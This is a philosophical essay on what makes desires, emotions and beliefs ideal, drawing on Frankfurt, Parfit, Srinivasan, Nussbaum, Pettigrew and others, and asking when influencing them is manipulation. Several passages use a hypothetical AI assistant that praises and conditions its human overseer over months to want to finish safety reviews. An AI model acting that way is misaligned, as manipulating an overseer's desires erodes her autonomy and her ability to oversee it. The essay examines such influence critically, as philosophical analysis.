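Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) offers a way to criticise a desire without asking what the person would want if she were better informed. People have desires about their own desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain desire, and a second-order volition as wanting a certain desire to be one's will, meaning the desire that actually produces action. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, his will isn't the one he wants. Frankfurt was explaining free will, but it is easy to turn his idea into the ideal that people should act on the desires they want to act on.

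How this applies to the overseer depends on how she feels about her urge to finish things. If she regards it as a nuisance that keeps her up at night, she is in the addict's position and the assistant has made it worse. But she may like being someone who can't leave a job half done, and want that urge to prevail even on a night when she thinks it would be wiser to rest. In that case the assistant's influence is not at fault by Frankfurt's standard, although it is by Noggle's. We must know her second-order volitions to tell these cases apart, and she may have none. Frankfurt uses the word "wanton" for someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him. A wanton can be clever about getting what he wants, but no influence could push his desires away from this ideal, because he has no second-order volitions for them to conflict with.

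Smith argued that a follower of Hume has no good reason to give second-order desires authority over whatever desire is strongest, since second-order desires are desires too. This objection is pressing in the overseer's case. If the assistant keeps praising her as someone who finishes things, and she becomes proud of the urge, her desires will meet Frankfurt's ideal better than before. We would need to look at where her pride came from, or appeal to some other ideal, to say that she is now worse off or that the assistant has manipulated her more deeply.

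### Pain on a Tuesday

Parfit thought that some final desires are irrational whatever else a person wants. He imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. No false belief explains this, since he knows that it will hurt, that he will be the one suffering, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar. Hume would have to say that his preference is no worse than ours. Parfit says it is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

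Parfit allows for odd tastes. He loves cold showers and others hate them, and neither preference is irrational. He objects to caring differently about two things that differ only in some arbitrary respect. Another of his imaginary men cares half as much about anything more than a year away, so he would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks of pain in eleven. This preference resembles the common habit of caring less about the distant future, but Parfit finds it more open to criticism because the man's concern drops abruptly at an arbitrary date.

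Sharon Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" replies to Parfit about people she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, reports that Street distinguishes two ways of imagining a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so he spends the rest of the week plotting against the person he will be on Tuesday, who then tries to undo the plot, almost as if someone else took over his body once a week. In the other, he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy and suggests that on Tuesdays he is detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might be on hot coals. If the pain doesn't really make him suffer, it seems sensible to schedule it for then.

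Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. To isolate the effect of the day, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and a machine that will give him the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If he picks the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks the intense suffering, he no longer looks reasonable.

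This seems a good answer to Street's description of Indy. But it relies on our finding the last choice irrational, and a determined follower of Hume can say that the man is very strange but has made no mistake. The exchange also shows that we need some facts about a person even to apply a standard that doesn't defer to his values. Before we criticise his preference, we have to know how pain feels to him on a Tuesday and whether he cares about the day itself.

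Finishing a safety review is worth something, so by this standard the overseer's desire isn't irrational in the way the man's is. People could still disagree about whether sleep is worth more. But if an assistant got her to want to finish before midnight simply because the date would then change, it would have given her a desire rather like the one Parfit criticises.

### Five verdicts on one night

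| Ideal for desire | Verdict on the assistant's influence | What we need to know to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting most what one judges best | It moved her away from the ideal, because she judges that she should rest | What she judges there is most reason to do |
| None for final desires; instrumental desires should rest on true beliefs and effective means | No fault if she wants to finish for its own sake; a fault if she wants to only because of an imaginary release | Which of her desires are final, and which beliefs the others depend on |
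| Wanting what her informed self would want her to want | Towards the ideal if a test needs rerunning; away from it if she will miss a failure through tiredness | The relevant facts, and how she would respond to them |
| Acting on the desires one wants to act on | Away from the ideal if she dislikes her urge to finish; no fault if she welcomes it | Her second-order volitions, if she has any |
| Wanting only what is worth wanting | Probably no fault, unless only the date attracts her | What attracts her about finishing, and what is worth wanting |

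The ideals that don't specify what is worth wanting also require the most knowledge of the person. We can apply Noggle's or Frankfurt's ideal without deciding whether sleep matters more than work, but only because the overseer has decided this herself, and we have to find out what she decided. With Parfit's standard we can set her opinion aside, but then we need our own, which other people may reject. We can check whether she has a false belief about the number of pages left without facing either problem.

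On Hume's view, final desires have no ideal to meet, so there is no such choice to make about them. But this leaves him without an explanation of one kind of manipulation. Suppose the assistant conditions the overseer over several months to want to finish reviews for their own sake. It tells her nothing false, and she becomes very good at finishing them. Most people would say the assistant had manipulated her, but her new desire involves neither of the faults Hume recognised. He could point out that the desire interferes with other things she wants, such as sleep, but a locked bedroom door would do that too without manipulating her. He could say that the assistant bypassed her deliberation, but on his view deliberation could not have counted for or against wanting to finish reviews for their own sake. Perhaps his best answer is that she doesn't want anyone to change her desires in this way.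 The fault would then lie in how the assistant treated her, and the desire it gave her would be as good as any other.

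## What makes an emotion ideal?

Hume's "passions" included emotions as well as desires, so on his view fear and anger also go wrong only when they rest on a false belief or lead someone to choose the wrong means. Most philosophers of emotion now think emotions can go wrong in other ways too. We tell people that they are overreacting, or that they ought to be sorry rather than annoyed, even when they have all their facts right.

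### Fittingness

Each kind of emotion presents its object in a particular way. Fear presents a thing as dangerous, anger presents an act as a wrong, and envy presents a rival as having something good that one lacks. An emotion is fitting if its object really is as the emotion presents it. Many philosophers compare fittingness to truth. The belief that a dog is in the garden is true if the dog is there, and fear of the dog is fitting if the dog is dangerous.

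Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson did much to make this idea standard in a 2000 paper. They point out that an emotion can fail to fit its object in shape (the kind of emotion it is) or in size (how strong it is). If you envy your neighbour's car and it is no better than yours, envy is the wrong kind of response. If the car is slightly better and you lie awake over it, envy may be the right kind, but yours is too strong.

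D'Arms and Jacobson also warn against what they call the moralistic fallacy. Yao explains that a philosopher commits it by inferring that an emotion misrepresents its object from the claim that the emotion is morally wrong to feel. According to a review of their 2023 book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that a racist joke can be funny, so someone may have a reason of fit to be amused by it and a moral reason not to be. The responses of virtuous people don't settle which emotions fit either, since virtuous people may not laugh at what is funny or fear what is fearsome.

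Whether an emotion is useful is a separate question from whether it is apt. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, imagines an unfaithful lover who says you shouldn't get angry because it will only make him cheat more. He may be right about the effect, and that may give you a reason to stay calm, but it doesn't show that he hasn't wronged you. Similarly, a bribe to believe something isn't evidence that it's true.

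Noggle calls ideal emotions "appropriate", which could mean fitting, morally acceptable or useful. Fit seems the best reading, because his examples depend on whether the situation is as the emotion presents it. If he meant moral acceptability, a comedian who got a laugh with a racist joke would count as manipulating his audience, which seems mistaken even though the joke is objectionable. But reading "appropriate" as fitting has the awkward implication that a friend manipulates you if, after your employer has treated you unjustly, she gets you to stop being angry for an hour so that you can do well in an interview elsewhere. She has moved your anger away from what fits, yet she seems to have done you a kindness. Barnhill's amendment to Noggle's account would excuse her, because it requires that falling short of the ideal typically be against the target's interests.

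### Three ways to fail

Othello's jealousy inherits an epistemic failure from his false belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful. We can discover that she has been faithful without knowing anything about the importance of fidelity. An emotion can inherit such a failure even when the person has reasoned well. Srinivasan considers someone who is angry that a friend missed a party, having justifiably but mistakenly concluded that the friend was wrong to stay away. She is inclined to call this anger excused but not apt, her word for fitting.

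Peter's anger at Mary for cancelling the picnic can be misplaced even if he believes nothing false about what happened. Noggle notes that sadness, anger, annoyance and shame all suit people who want something to be the case and think that it isn't. Peter wants the picnic and knows there won't be one, but that belief and desire don't determine which of these emotions he should feel. According to Srinivasan, if I am disappointed that you betrayed me, I imply that I wish you hadn't, whereas if I am angry, I imply that you shouldn't have. Whether Peter should be angry therefore depends on whether Mary did wrong. Facts can help him judge this, such as whether she was ill or just had a better offer. But if he learns that she cancelled because her sister asked for help moving house, he still has to decide whether that is a good enough reason to let down two friends, and no further fact about the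 day will settle that.

We might treat this as another false belief, that Mary wronged him. Some philosophers, including Martha Nussbaum, think that anger is or contains a judgment of this kind. Srinivasan disagrees, because she thinks we can be angry about a betrayal without believing that it was wrong. Even if Nussbaum is right and Peter's anger involves a false belief, that belief is about what friends owe each other, and we can't call it false without making a moral judgment ourselves.

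Whether making someone feel guilty is manipulative can depend on such judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, guilt trips work by making people feel inappropriate or excessive guilt. But if what the target prefers to do is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it is perhaps not manipulation. Suppose a man makes his sister feel guilty for eating meat, without exaggerating anything. Two people who heard the whole conversation and agree about everything she came to believe could still disagree about whether he manipulated her, because they disagree about whether eating meat is wrong.

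Gretel's sympathy for the sulking Hansel is the right kind of emotion, since he really is disappointed, but it makes his wish count for too much. De Sousa, whom Noggle quotes, says that emotions limit which information we take into account, which inferences we draw and which options we seriously consider. He compares this to chairing a committee, where choosing the questions gives the chair a good deal of influence over the answers. To say that Gretel's sympathy has distorted her thinking in this way, we need to know how much Hansel's wish ought to count. That is unusually easy here because they agreed to take turns and he chose last time.

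Most situations don't involve an agreement like that. Noggle also mentions in a footnote that our emotions partly determine what is important to us. A father's love for his daughter makes her school play important to him and draws his attention to it on a busy afternoon. We couldn't judge whether the play deserved so much of his attention without considering his love, because that love is part of why the play is important to him.

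### What the person wants

According to Noggle, positive emotions such as joy and hope are appropriate when people want something to be so and think that it is, or probably is. Negative emotions such as fear and anger are appropriate when people want it to be so but think that it isn't, or probably isn't. Suppose a farmer in a drought and a couple about to marry outdoors hear the same forecast of rain and believe it equally. The farmer's joy and the couple's dismay are both appropriate. We could check their beliefs by waiting to see whether it rains, but we can't judge their feelings without knowing what they wanted.

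The rule applies to whatever desires people have, however they acquired them. If an assistant has conditioned an overseer to want to finish reviews for their own sake, her delight at finishing one fully satisfies the rule, and any fault must lie in the desire.

The rule works less well for guilt. If a man steals from a friend and has no wish to have acted differently, the rule implies that guilt would not suit him, but most of us would say he should feel it. Anger, as Srinivasan describes it, raises the same problem, because it concerns how things ought to be and not how someone wishes they were. A woman whose colleagues have treated her with contempt for so long that she no longer wants anything better still has something to be angry about. For emotions like these, fit seems to depend on what is right, whether or not the person cares about it.

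At the other extreme, Pál-Wallin denies in *Affective Engagement* that emotions represent their objects at all, and so denies that fit is a kind of accuracy. He thinks that when we feel an emotion, we are engaging with something in a way that expresses our cares, concerns and commitments. Whether an emotion fits is therefore relative to the person, and we can settle it only by considering everything she cares about. This suits joy and grief well, since we don't expect strangers to grieve as a family does. But it has trouble with the thief, because it seems to imply that his lack of guilt is fitting as long as he is consistently callous.

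### A week's records

Suppose an overseer learns that tonight's server move has a 1 percent chance of destroying the past week's records. Her credence is exactly 0.01, and the evidence supports that number. Her belief is as good as it could be, but how should she feel about the risk?

If the records are routine logs that nobody reads, mild annoyance at the interruption is about right. If they are notes that her team could reconstruct in 40 hours, she should be concerned. If they are the only evidence of how a system behaved in a test that nobody can repeat, and a decision that affects many people depends on them, alarm would be fitting even at 1 percent.

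Calculating the expected loss helps her decide what to do, but not what to feel. A 1% chance of losing 40 hours of work is an expected loss of 24 minutes, so it would be worth spending up to 24 minutes on a backup that removed the risk, if an hour of work counts the same whoever does it. A meeting that is certain to waste 24 minutes has the same expected loss, but it warrants irritation rather than worry. For the test that nobody can repeat, she can't do the calculation until she has decided how bad the loss would be.

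Anyone could check some of the differences between these versions, such as whether a copy exists. But two overseers could face the same facts and still differ in what they should feel. One joined the project last month, while the other has worked on it for ten years, and the records include the last notes of her colleague, who has just died. A message with "1 percent" in large red letters might suit her but be disproportionate for the newcomer, although both would learn the same fact from it.

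An overseer who cares too little is a harder case. Suppose the records protect the public, but she is bored with her job and wouldn't much mind losing them. By Noggle's rule, mild annoyance is the right response for her, and Pál-Wallin's view seems to imply the same. If fit depends on how bad the loss would really be, she is too calm, and a colleague who alarmed her would improve her emotions. We can reach the first verdict by knowing what she cares about, but for the second we have to decide what she ought to care about.

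### Is anger ever apt?

The disagreements so far have been about what an emotional ideal requires in a given case, but philosophers have also disagreed for more than two thousand years about whether anger is ever fitting. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person gets angry at the right time and in the right way. The Stoics wanted to eliminate anger, and Seneca called it the most hideous and frenzied of the emotions. Bommarito, in *Virtuous and Vicious Anger*, places Hume nearer to Aristotle but notes that Hume sounds almost apologetic when he describes anger as an indulgence to human nature.

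Srinivasan attributes to the Stoics the argument that anger inevitably does more harm than good. That argument alone has no bearing on whether anger is fitting, but the Stoics also held that virtue is the only true good. Someone who insults you or takes your property can't take your virtue, so on the Stoic view your anger greatly overrates what you have lost.

Nussbaum argues against anger in a different way in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016). She thinks that anger by its nature includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. *What is anger?* (2016) quotes her example of Angela, who is in pain because someone has damaged what she cares about. If Angela focuses only on the wrongfulness of the act and campaigns to prevent others like it, she isn't yet angry in the traditional sense. She is angry when she tries to mend the damage by making the offender suffer. Thomason's review of *Anger and Forgiveness*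 describes the two "roads" that Nussbaum thinks are then open to Angela. The first is payback, where Angela supposes that the offender's pain will cancel hers, which Nussbaum calls magical thinking. The second is status, where she treats the injury as a loss of rank, so that lowering the offender really would raise her. This is at least coherent, but Nussbaum thinks it narcissistic to care so much about rank. Her earlier article *Transitional Anger* (2015) combines the two charges, arguing that anger rests either on futile magical thinking or on defective values. She makes an exception for a rare state she calls Transition-Anger, whose whole content, according to Prospect's review of *Anger and Forgiveness*, is "How outrageous. Something should be done about that."

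The first charge is that angry people hold a false belief about cause and effect. The second is plainly a judgment about what matters. Someone who greatly valued her standing among her equals, as many people in honour cultures have, would not accept that her values were defective.

Srinivasan replies that anger needn't involve a wish for revenge. When a friend betrays us, we may want her to recognise the pain she has caused. That recognition may hurt her, but we don't want her to suffer some unrelated harm, such as a broken leg. Srinivasan cites Myles Burnyeat's suggestion that anger without vengefulness became common as Christianity weakened the old code of honour, so the ancients may have been right about their own anger but not about ours. On her account, anger is apt only if it responds to a genuine wrong that the person knows about, arises from that wrong, and is in proportion to it.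 Lifelong fury at a guest who lied about enjoying one's cooking fails the last condition. Srinivasan leaves open whether the angry person needs some connection to the wrong, as when someone today is angry about the burning of witches.

She grants for the sake of argument that anger usually makes things worse. Her main example is a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, in which the conservative editor William F. Buckley answered James Baldwin's account of the wrongs done to black Americans by asking what good it did to dwell on them. She argues that Baldwin's anger could have been apt even if Buckley's advice was sound. She compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty, which has a value beyond knowing that something is beautiful. People lose something when they have every reason to be angry but must avoid anger because it would make their situation worse. She calls having to choose between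 apt anger and their own interests "affective injustice".

Part of this dispute is about what the word "anger" covers. Some of the anger that Srinivasan defends could count as Transition-Anger for Nussbaum, and *What is anger?* observes that Nussbaum decides what counts as anger mainly by conceptual analysis. Srinivasan seems right that ordinary anger often seeks an apology more than a punishment. But the two would still disagree about a friend's betrayal. Srinivasan thinks it can be fitting to want the friend to suffer by sharing in one's pain. Someone closer to Nussbaum could say that the friend's recognition is worth wanting and the suffering is only a regrettable part of it. Later writers disagree too. *Reframing Affective Injustice* allows that anger is natural, and may be permissible and even useful, but doubts that it can be apt. According to Ohio State University's *Professor Justin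 D’Arms new book has been published*, D'Arms and Jacobson's book holds that every emotion is sometimes fitting.

People who agree with Srinivasan about what makes anger apt can still disagree about which anger is apt. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds her argument persuasive but points out that we need an independent theory of morality to anchor judgments of aptness. Srinivasan's later examples support his point. In an interview, Srinivasan and Law's *The Aptness of Anger* (2026), she says that some of the anger of Trump voters is inapt because it is about the loss of a traditional, racially homogeneous America to which nobody was entitled. She says that some of it is a response to real economic insecurity but is directed at migrants and minorities when it should be directed at the very rich. Many of those voters would reject both descriptions, and they could do so while accepting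 her general account of what makes anger apt.

### Fear of lethal danger

Anger may be an unfair test, since few emotions are so controversial. Almost everyone agrees that fear is fitting when a tornado is approaching. A Stoic would disagree because he didn't count death as an evil, but few people today share that view. Srinivasan says in the interview that people across cultures, and even many other mammals, seem to express the basic emotions in similar ways. That is evidence that people share the emotions, but weaker evidence that they share standards for them, since two people can scowl in the same way at different things. We hardly need such evidence, though, to show that people share standards for fear of falling, drowning or being eaten.

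Philosophers also disagree about how far the standards for fear depend on our emotional responses. D'Arms and Jacobson hold that we can't state when fear, pride or amusement is fitting without referring to those responses. Berker's *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?* (2025) challenges this claim. His challenge seems more plausible for fear than for amusement. If we say that fear fits whatever is likely to cause serious injury, a doctor or an engineer could tell us a good deal about when to be afraid. It is less clear whom we could consult about what is funny.

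The contrast with belief is therefore one of degree. Fear of lethal danger is close to belief, since there is little left to argue about once we know the danger, while anger and guilt are much less close. We can judge fear of a tornado without asking people what they value, but only because we already know that nearly all want to live. People also agree mostly on which emotion is appropriate, and much less on how strong it should be. Suppose a surgeon tells two patients that an operation carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. One thinks about it for days and the other forgets it by lunchtime. Both believe the number and want to live, and it isn't obvious that either is making a mistake.

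## Do values enter the ideals for belief after all?

The surgeon's two patients believe the same number but feel differently about it. Two people who hear the same number can also form different beliefs. One patient concludes that she will survive the operation, while another concludes only that she very probably will. Both understood the surgeon, but they differ in how sure they have to be before they believe something outright. No further fact about the operation would show which of them is right.

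### Gaining truth and avoiding error

In 1877 W. K. Clifford wrote that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. William James replied in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that we have two aims in forming beliefs, to gain truth and to avoid error, and that they conflict, because believing more readily gains us more truths but also exposes us to more errors. James thought that our feelings decide how we weigh the two aims, and that a person who would rather believe nothing than believe a lie merely shows a "private horror of becoming a dupe".

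Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, gives a simple model of this conflict, which he draws from work by Thomas Kelly, Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. Suppose a true belief has value R, a false one has value −W, and suspending judgment has value 0. If a person's credence in a proposition is p, the expected value of believing it is pR − (1 − p)W. This is positive when p is greater than W/(R + W), so that fraction is the threshold for belief.

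Suppose an urn holds seven purple balls and three green ones, and someone is about to draw one at random. Two onlookers have a credence of 0.7 that it will be purple, and both set R at 1. The first sets W at 1, so her threshold is 0.5. Believing that the ball will be purple has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for her, so she should believe it. The second minds error more and sets W at 4, so his threshold is 0.8. The expected value for him is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so he should suspend judgment.

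Some settings of R and W look like mistakes whatever a person's temperament. If R were 2 and W were 1, someone could believe both that the ball will be purple and that it won't. One belief must be true and the other false, so they would be certain to gain 1 overall. Pettigrew's earlier paper *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) shows that unless W is greater than R, no alternative is guaranteed to beat contradicting oneself. This is a good reason, independent of anyone's feelings, to count errors more heavily than truths. The upper limit on W relative to R is less clear. Pettigrew suggests that we might permit a W of 3 with an R of 2 (a threshold of 0.6), but not a W of 1,000 with an R of 1 (a threshold of about 0.999).

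Isaac Levi also thought of belief as a gamble. According to *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006), he treated truth and information as the basic cognitive values. An onlooker who believes only that the ball will be purple or green can't be wrong, but his belief gives him no information about the draw. Levi thought a person could be more or less cautious in seeking the truth without any moral or practical purpose. If he was right, the values that enter here are cognitive. We need to know how much the onlookers mind being wrong, but not whether either of them has money on the draw.

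An adviser who wants to keep even these values out can report a credence and leave the threshold to the listener. This works for the urn because the bold onlooker and the cautious one should have the same credence, however they balance truth against error. Horowitz explains in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* that the usual measures of accuracy differ in how heavily they penalise large errors, but each implies that someone whose evidence makes purple 0.7 likely can expect to do best with a credence of 0.7.

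Another reason to prefer credences is that a threshold rule for belief can lead us to believe claims that we know aren't all true. With R at 1 and W at 3, the threshold is 0.75. If exactly one of nine equally likely hypotheses is true, each has a probability of about 0.89 of being false. By this rule we should then believe that each one is false, though we know that one is true. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, counts such results among the well-known problems for any view on which belief is just credence above a threshold.

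Still, people do believe things outright, and others can influence what they believe outright without changing their credences. Suppose a woman is 0.7 confident that a used car's engine is sound but hasn't made up her mind. The salesman gives her no more evidence, but he laughs about customers who never trust anybody, until she decides that the engine is sound. Her credence is still 0.7, and the engine may well be fine. Whether she now believes this on too little evidence depends on how much she minds being wrong, which isn't a fact about the car.

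### Starting credences

We know what the urn contains, so we know what credence to report. Most evidence allows more than one credence. Suppose a test result is six times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, anyone who learns the result should multiply her odds on the hypothesis by six. Someone who began with a credence of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) now has a credence of 0.86 (odds of 6 to 1). Someone who began with 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) now has 0.40 (odds of 6 to 9). Both have responded to the result correctly, but one now thinks the hypothesis is probably true and the other thinks it is probably false.

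Philosophers call these starting credences priors. If evidence always determines one correct credence, there must be one right set of priors. Defenders of uniqueness think there is, and permissivists think there isn't. Pettigrew is a permissivist, and mentions two kinds of evidence that seem to support his side. The first is complex evidence. Two days after the 2020 American presidential election, he and his friends were following the same counts on the same websites, and some were nearly certain that Joe Biden would win while others had middling credences. The uncounted districts favoured Biden, but the experts who said so had just made several bad predictions. The second kind is sparse evidence, such as that of Pettigrew's six-year-old godson, who knew only that Joe, Donald and Jo were running. If he divides his credence equally among the three, Joe gets a third. If he first divides it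 between Joe winning and Joe losing, Joe gets a half. It is hard to say what mistake the boy would make either way.

Daniel Greco and Brian Hedden argue that several responses can't be rational at once, because we ought to defer to what is rational and couldn't do so if there were several. Pettigrew (2022), in *What Is the Value of Rationality?*, answers that this argument relies on a false principle of deference. Even if he is right and rational people can have different priors, it doesn't follow that the priors express their values.

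Pettigrew argues that values do enter the ideals for belief, because those ideals express attitudes to epistemic risk. Before someone has any evidence, she has no probabilities with which to calculate her expected accuracy, so she needs another way to choose her credences. In the simplest case, with two rival hypotheses, Pettigrew has her give some weight to the best outcome and the rest to the worst. We can measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.5 whichever hypothesis is true. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 score 0.08 if the favoured hypothesis is true and 1.28 if it is false. Someone who gives the best case a weight of 0.8 rates these bolder credences at 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32, so she prefers them to an even split. Someone who weights the two cases equally rates them at 0.68, so she prefers the even split.

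However, the calculation doesn't show which of the two hypotheses the bold person should favour. Schwarz thinks this sort of gap is the biggest flaw in Pettigrew's account. He imagines someone stranded on an island where the first 17 birds she sees are green. She should expect the next one to be green. But the most cautious prior treats every sequence of colours as equally likely, so she would learn nothing about the next bird from the first 17. Two equally bold priors could lead her to expect green or blue, and her attitude to risk can't explain why only the one favouring green is sensible.

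Horowitz doubts that we should think of priors as values. In one of her examples, two people see the same polls and end up with credences of 0.7 and 0.6 that the Democrat will win. One thinks a candidate who leads now will probably still lead in six months, and the other thinks a lot can change in that time. They disagree about elections, and they might still disagree if they had the same values and disliked error equally. Horowitz allows that we could loosely describe someone who favours simpler hypotheses as valuing simplicity, but she thinks that priors, like other credences, should aim at truth. This seems right about the polls, since the records of past elections would help to settle that dispute. So the choice of priors gives us strong reason to think that fit with the evidence is a contested ideal, but only weak reason to think that it is value-laden.

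An adviser can often avoid relying on his own priors by reporting how strong the evidence is. He can say that a result is six times more likely if the hypothesis is true, and let each listener multiply her own odds by six. This gets harder when a hypothesis covers several possibilities. Suppose an alarm is nine times more likely than usual if a machine has a serious fault, and three times more likely if it has a minor one. If the two kinds of fault are equally common, the alarm is six times more likely given a fault. If minor faults are five times as common, it is only four times more likely. To avoid relying on a view about how common each kind is, the adviser has to report the nine and the three separately, and a realistic case might involve dozens of numbers.

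### Mistakes that hurt people

Richard Rudner's "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) gives values a larger role. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In the passage that *Inductive Risk* quotes, Rudner says that how strong it must be depends on the importance, "in the typically ethical sense", of making a mistake. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Rudner's threshold, like James's, depends on how bad a mistake would be, but Rudner also counts harm to other people.

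Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should say how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them. Suppose a laboratory finds a probability of 0.95 that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That might be good enough for an experiment on mice, but nobody would give the batch to children. The scientist may not know who will use it, and if she reports 0.95, each user can decide whether that is enough. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who assigns a probability of 0.95 thereby accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95, and must decide whether she has enough evidence for it. Jeffrey denied this, and he seems right about credences. I can be fairly confident that it will rain without forming any view about exactly how confident I am.

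Gerhard Schurz has suggested how scientists could give practical advice without choosing a threshold for everyone. Suppose seismologists think there is a 5 percent chance of a serious earthquake in the next few days. They can tell residents that leaving makes sense if being at home in an earthquake would be more than 20 times as bad as the trouble of leaving. Residents can then decide whether to stay or go by their own values.

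Heather Douglas argued in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) that this comes too late, because scientists must also make risky choices while producing the evidence. Her main example is research on whether dioxins cause liver cancer in rats. Before anyone can calculate a probability, pathologists must decide which tissue slides show cancer, and some slides are borderline. If they count every borderline slide as cancer, dioxins may look more dangerous than they are, and governments may regulate industry too strictly. If they count none, the public may get too little protection.

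Pathologists can avoid a single choice by reporting a range. If 20 of 100 rats clearly had cancer and another 10 were borderline, they can report a rate of between 20 and 30 percent. But a long study involves many choices, and nobody could read a report that gave a range for every one. *Inductive Risk* quotes Douglas's later conclusion (2009) that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

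Douglas is probably right that values affect most of the evidence we get, but it doesn't follow that they affect what it takes for a belief to fit that evidence. A reader who knows that the pathologists counted every borderline slide as cancer should be less impressed by a high cancer rate, whether she owns a paper mill or lives downstream of one.

### Stakes

James and Rudner left open whether practical stakes can affect what someone knows. In "Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification" (2002), Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue that they can. In one of their examples, you are in Boston waiting for a train to Providence, and another passenger says he was told when he bought his ticket that it stops at Foxboro. You don't much care, and it seems that you now know it stops there. In a second version, your career depends on getting to Foxboro as soon as possible, and you overhear the same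 remark. Now it seems you had better check. Fantl and McGrath explain the difference by arguing that if you know the train stops at Foxboro, you can rationally act as if it does. In the second version you can't, so on their view you don't know, although your evidence is no worse than before.

Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment. We can roughly represent it in James's model by adding the practical harm of a mistake to W. If W rises from 4 to 99 while R stays at 1, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.99, and a credence of 0.95 is no longer enough.

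Opponents reply that the stakes affect what you should do next, not what you know. People sometimes go back to check a door that they know they locked. The view that stakes affect knowledge also implies that you could come to know where the train stops by losing your job, since your career would no longer depend on getting to Foxboro. Fantl and McGrath can accept this if they think that giving up the connection between knowledge and action would be even stranger, but it still counts against their view.

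Rima Basu and Sarah Moss think that moral considerations can have a similar effect. In a standard example, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington in 1995 when a white woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the other Black men at the club worked there. Suppose nine out of ten did, and she had no other evidence. With W at 4, a credence of 0.9 would be enough for belief. Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, and that we need more evidence when it might. If this possible wrong raised W to 19, the threshold would be 0.95 and the woman should have suspended judgment.

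We may not need Basu's view to find fault with the woman. Franklin recalled that the club's attendants all wore uniforms, and he wasn't wearing one, so she ignored excellent evidence. If we removed that evidence from the story, we could still say that her fault was moral and not epistemic. D'Arms and Jacobson warned against inferring that a joke isn't funny from the claim that it is wrong to laugh, and it seems just as risky to infer that a belief lacks support from the claim that it is wrong to hold. Basu has a good answer to this. If we may believe things without being certain of them, something other than the evidence has to determine how much evidence is enough.

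The answer is less convincing for credences. If nine in ten really are attendants and the woman knows nothing else, a credence of 0.9 that Franklin is one seems to be exactly what her evidence supports, even though it would be wrong to hand him her coat. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), however, Moss argues that even an opinion like "he is probably an attendant" can be knowledge or fail to be. Someone who forms that opinion from statistics about race may fail to keep in mind, as she morally should, that he could be an exception. If Moss is right, an adviser can't avoid moral questions just by talking about probabilities. But her claim is about when such an opinion is knowledge, and one can accept it and still think that 0.9 fits the woman's evidence.

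The dispute affects which influences count as manipulation. Suppose a lobbyist exaggerates the cost of acting on a report until a minister stops believing its conclusion. He says nothing about whether the conclusion is true. We can fault him for giving her a false belief about the cost. But a follower of Fantl and McGrath can't say whether she should still believe the conclusion without finding out how bad a mistake would really be for her, which depends partly on what she is trying to achieve.

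### Relevance

None of this affects truth. Whether the train stops at Foxboro has nothing to do with anyone's career. But Noggle's other ideal for belief is relevance, and he knew of no procedure for deciding what is relevant. (He adds that the lack of one has troubled researchers in artificial intelligence too.)

Part of the ideal is easy to free from values. We can say that a fact is relevant to a question if it should change someone's credence in one of the answers. Once we know how Desdemona's handkerchief left her possession, it isn't relevant in this sense to whether she has been unfaithful. It is harder to keep values out of deciding which questions a person should ask.

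Noggle describes a case where two people are having dinner with a third whose affection they both want. One of the rivals is a chemist who tends to brood about his work over meals. The other mentions a new finding that bears on his research, and he starts brooding. The finding is true, and he may be grateful to hear about it. Noggle counts the remark as manipulation because the speaker wants to distract the chemist from what she thinks matters for him that evening. But if he would much rather solve his research problem than win anyone's affection, then by his own priorities the finding is the most relevant thing he has heard all night.

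Decision theorists measure how useful a piece of information is by how much better a person could expect to choose if she had it. Suppose a donor is about to give $100 to a charity, believing that $80 will reach people in a famine. In fact only $40 will, and another charity would pass on $70. If she wants to feed as many people as possible, learning this will lead her to switch and get $30 more to them. If she is giving because her brother runs the first charity, learning this won't change her choice, so it is not useful for her decision.

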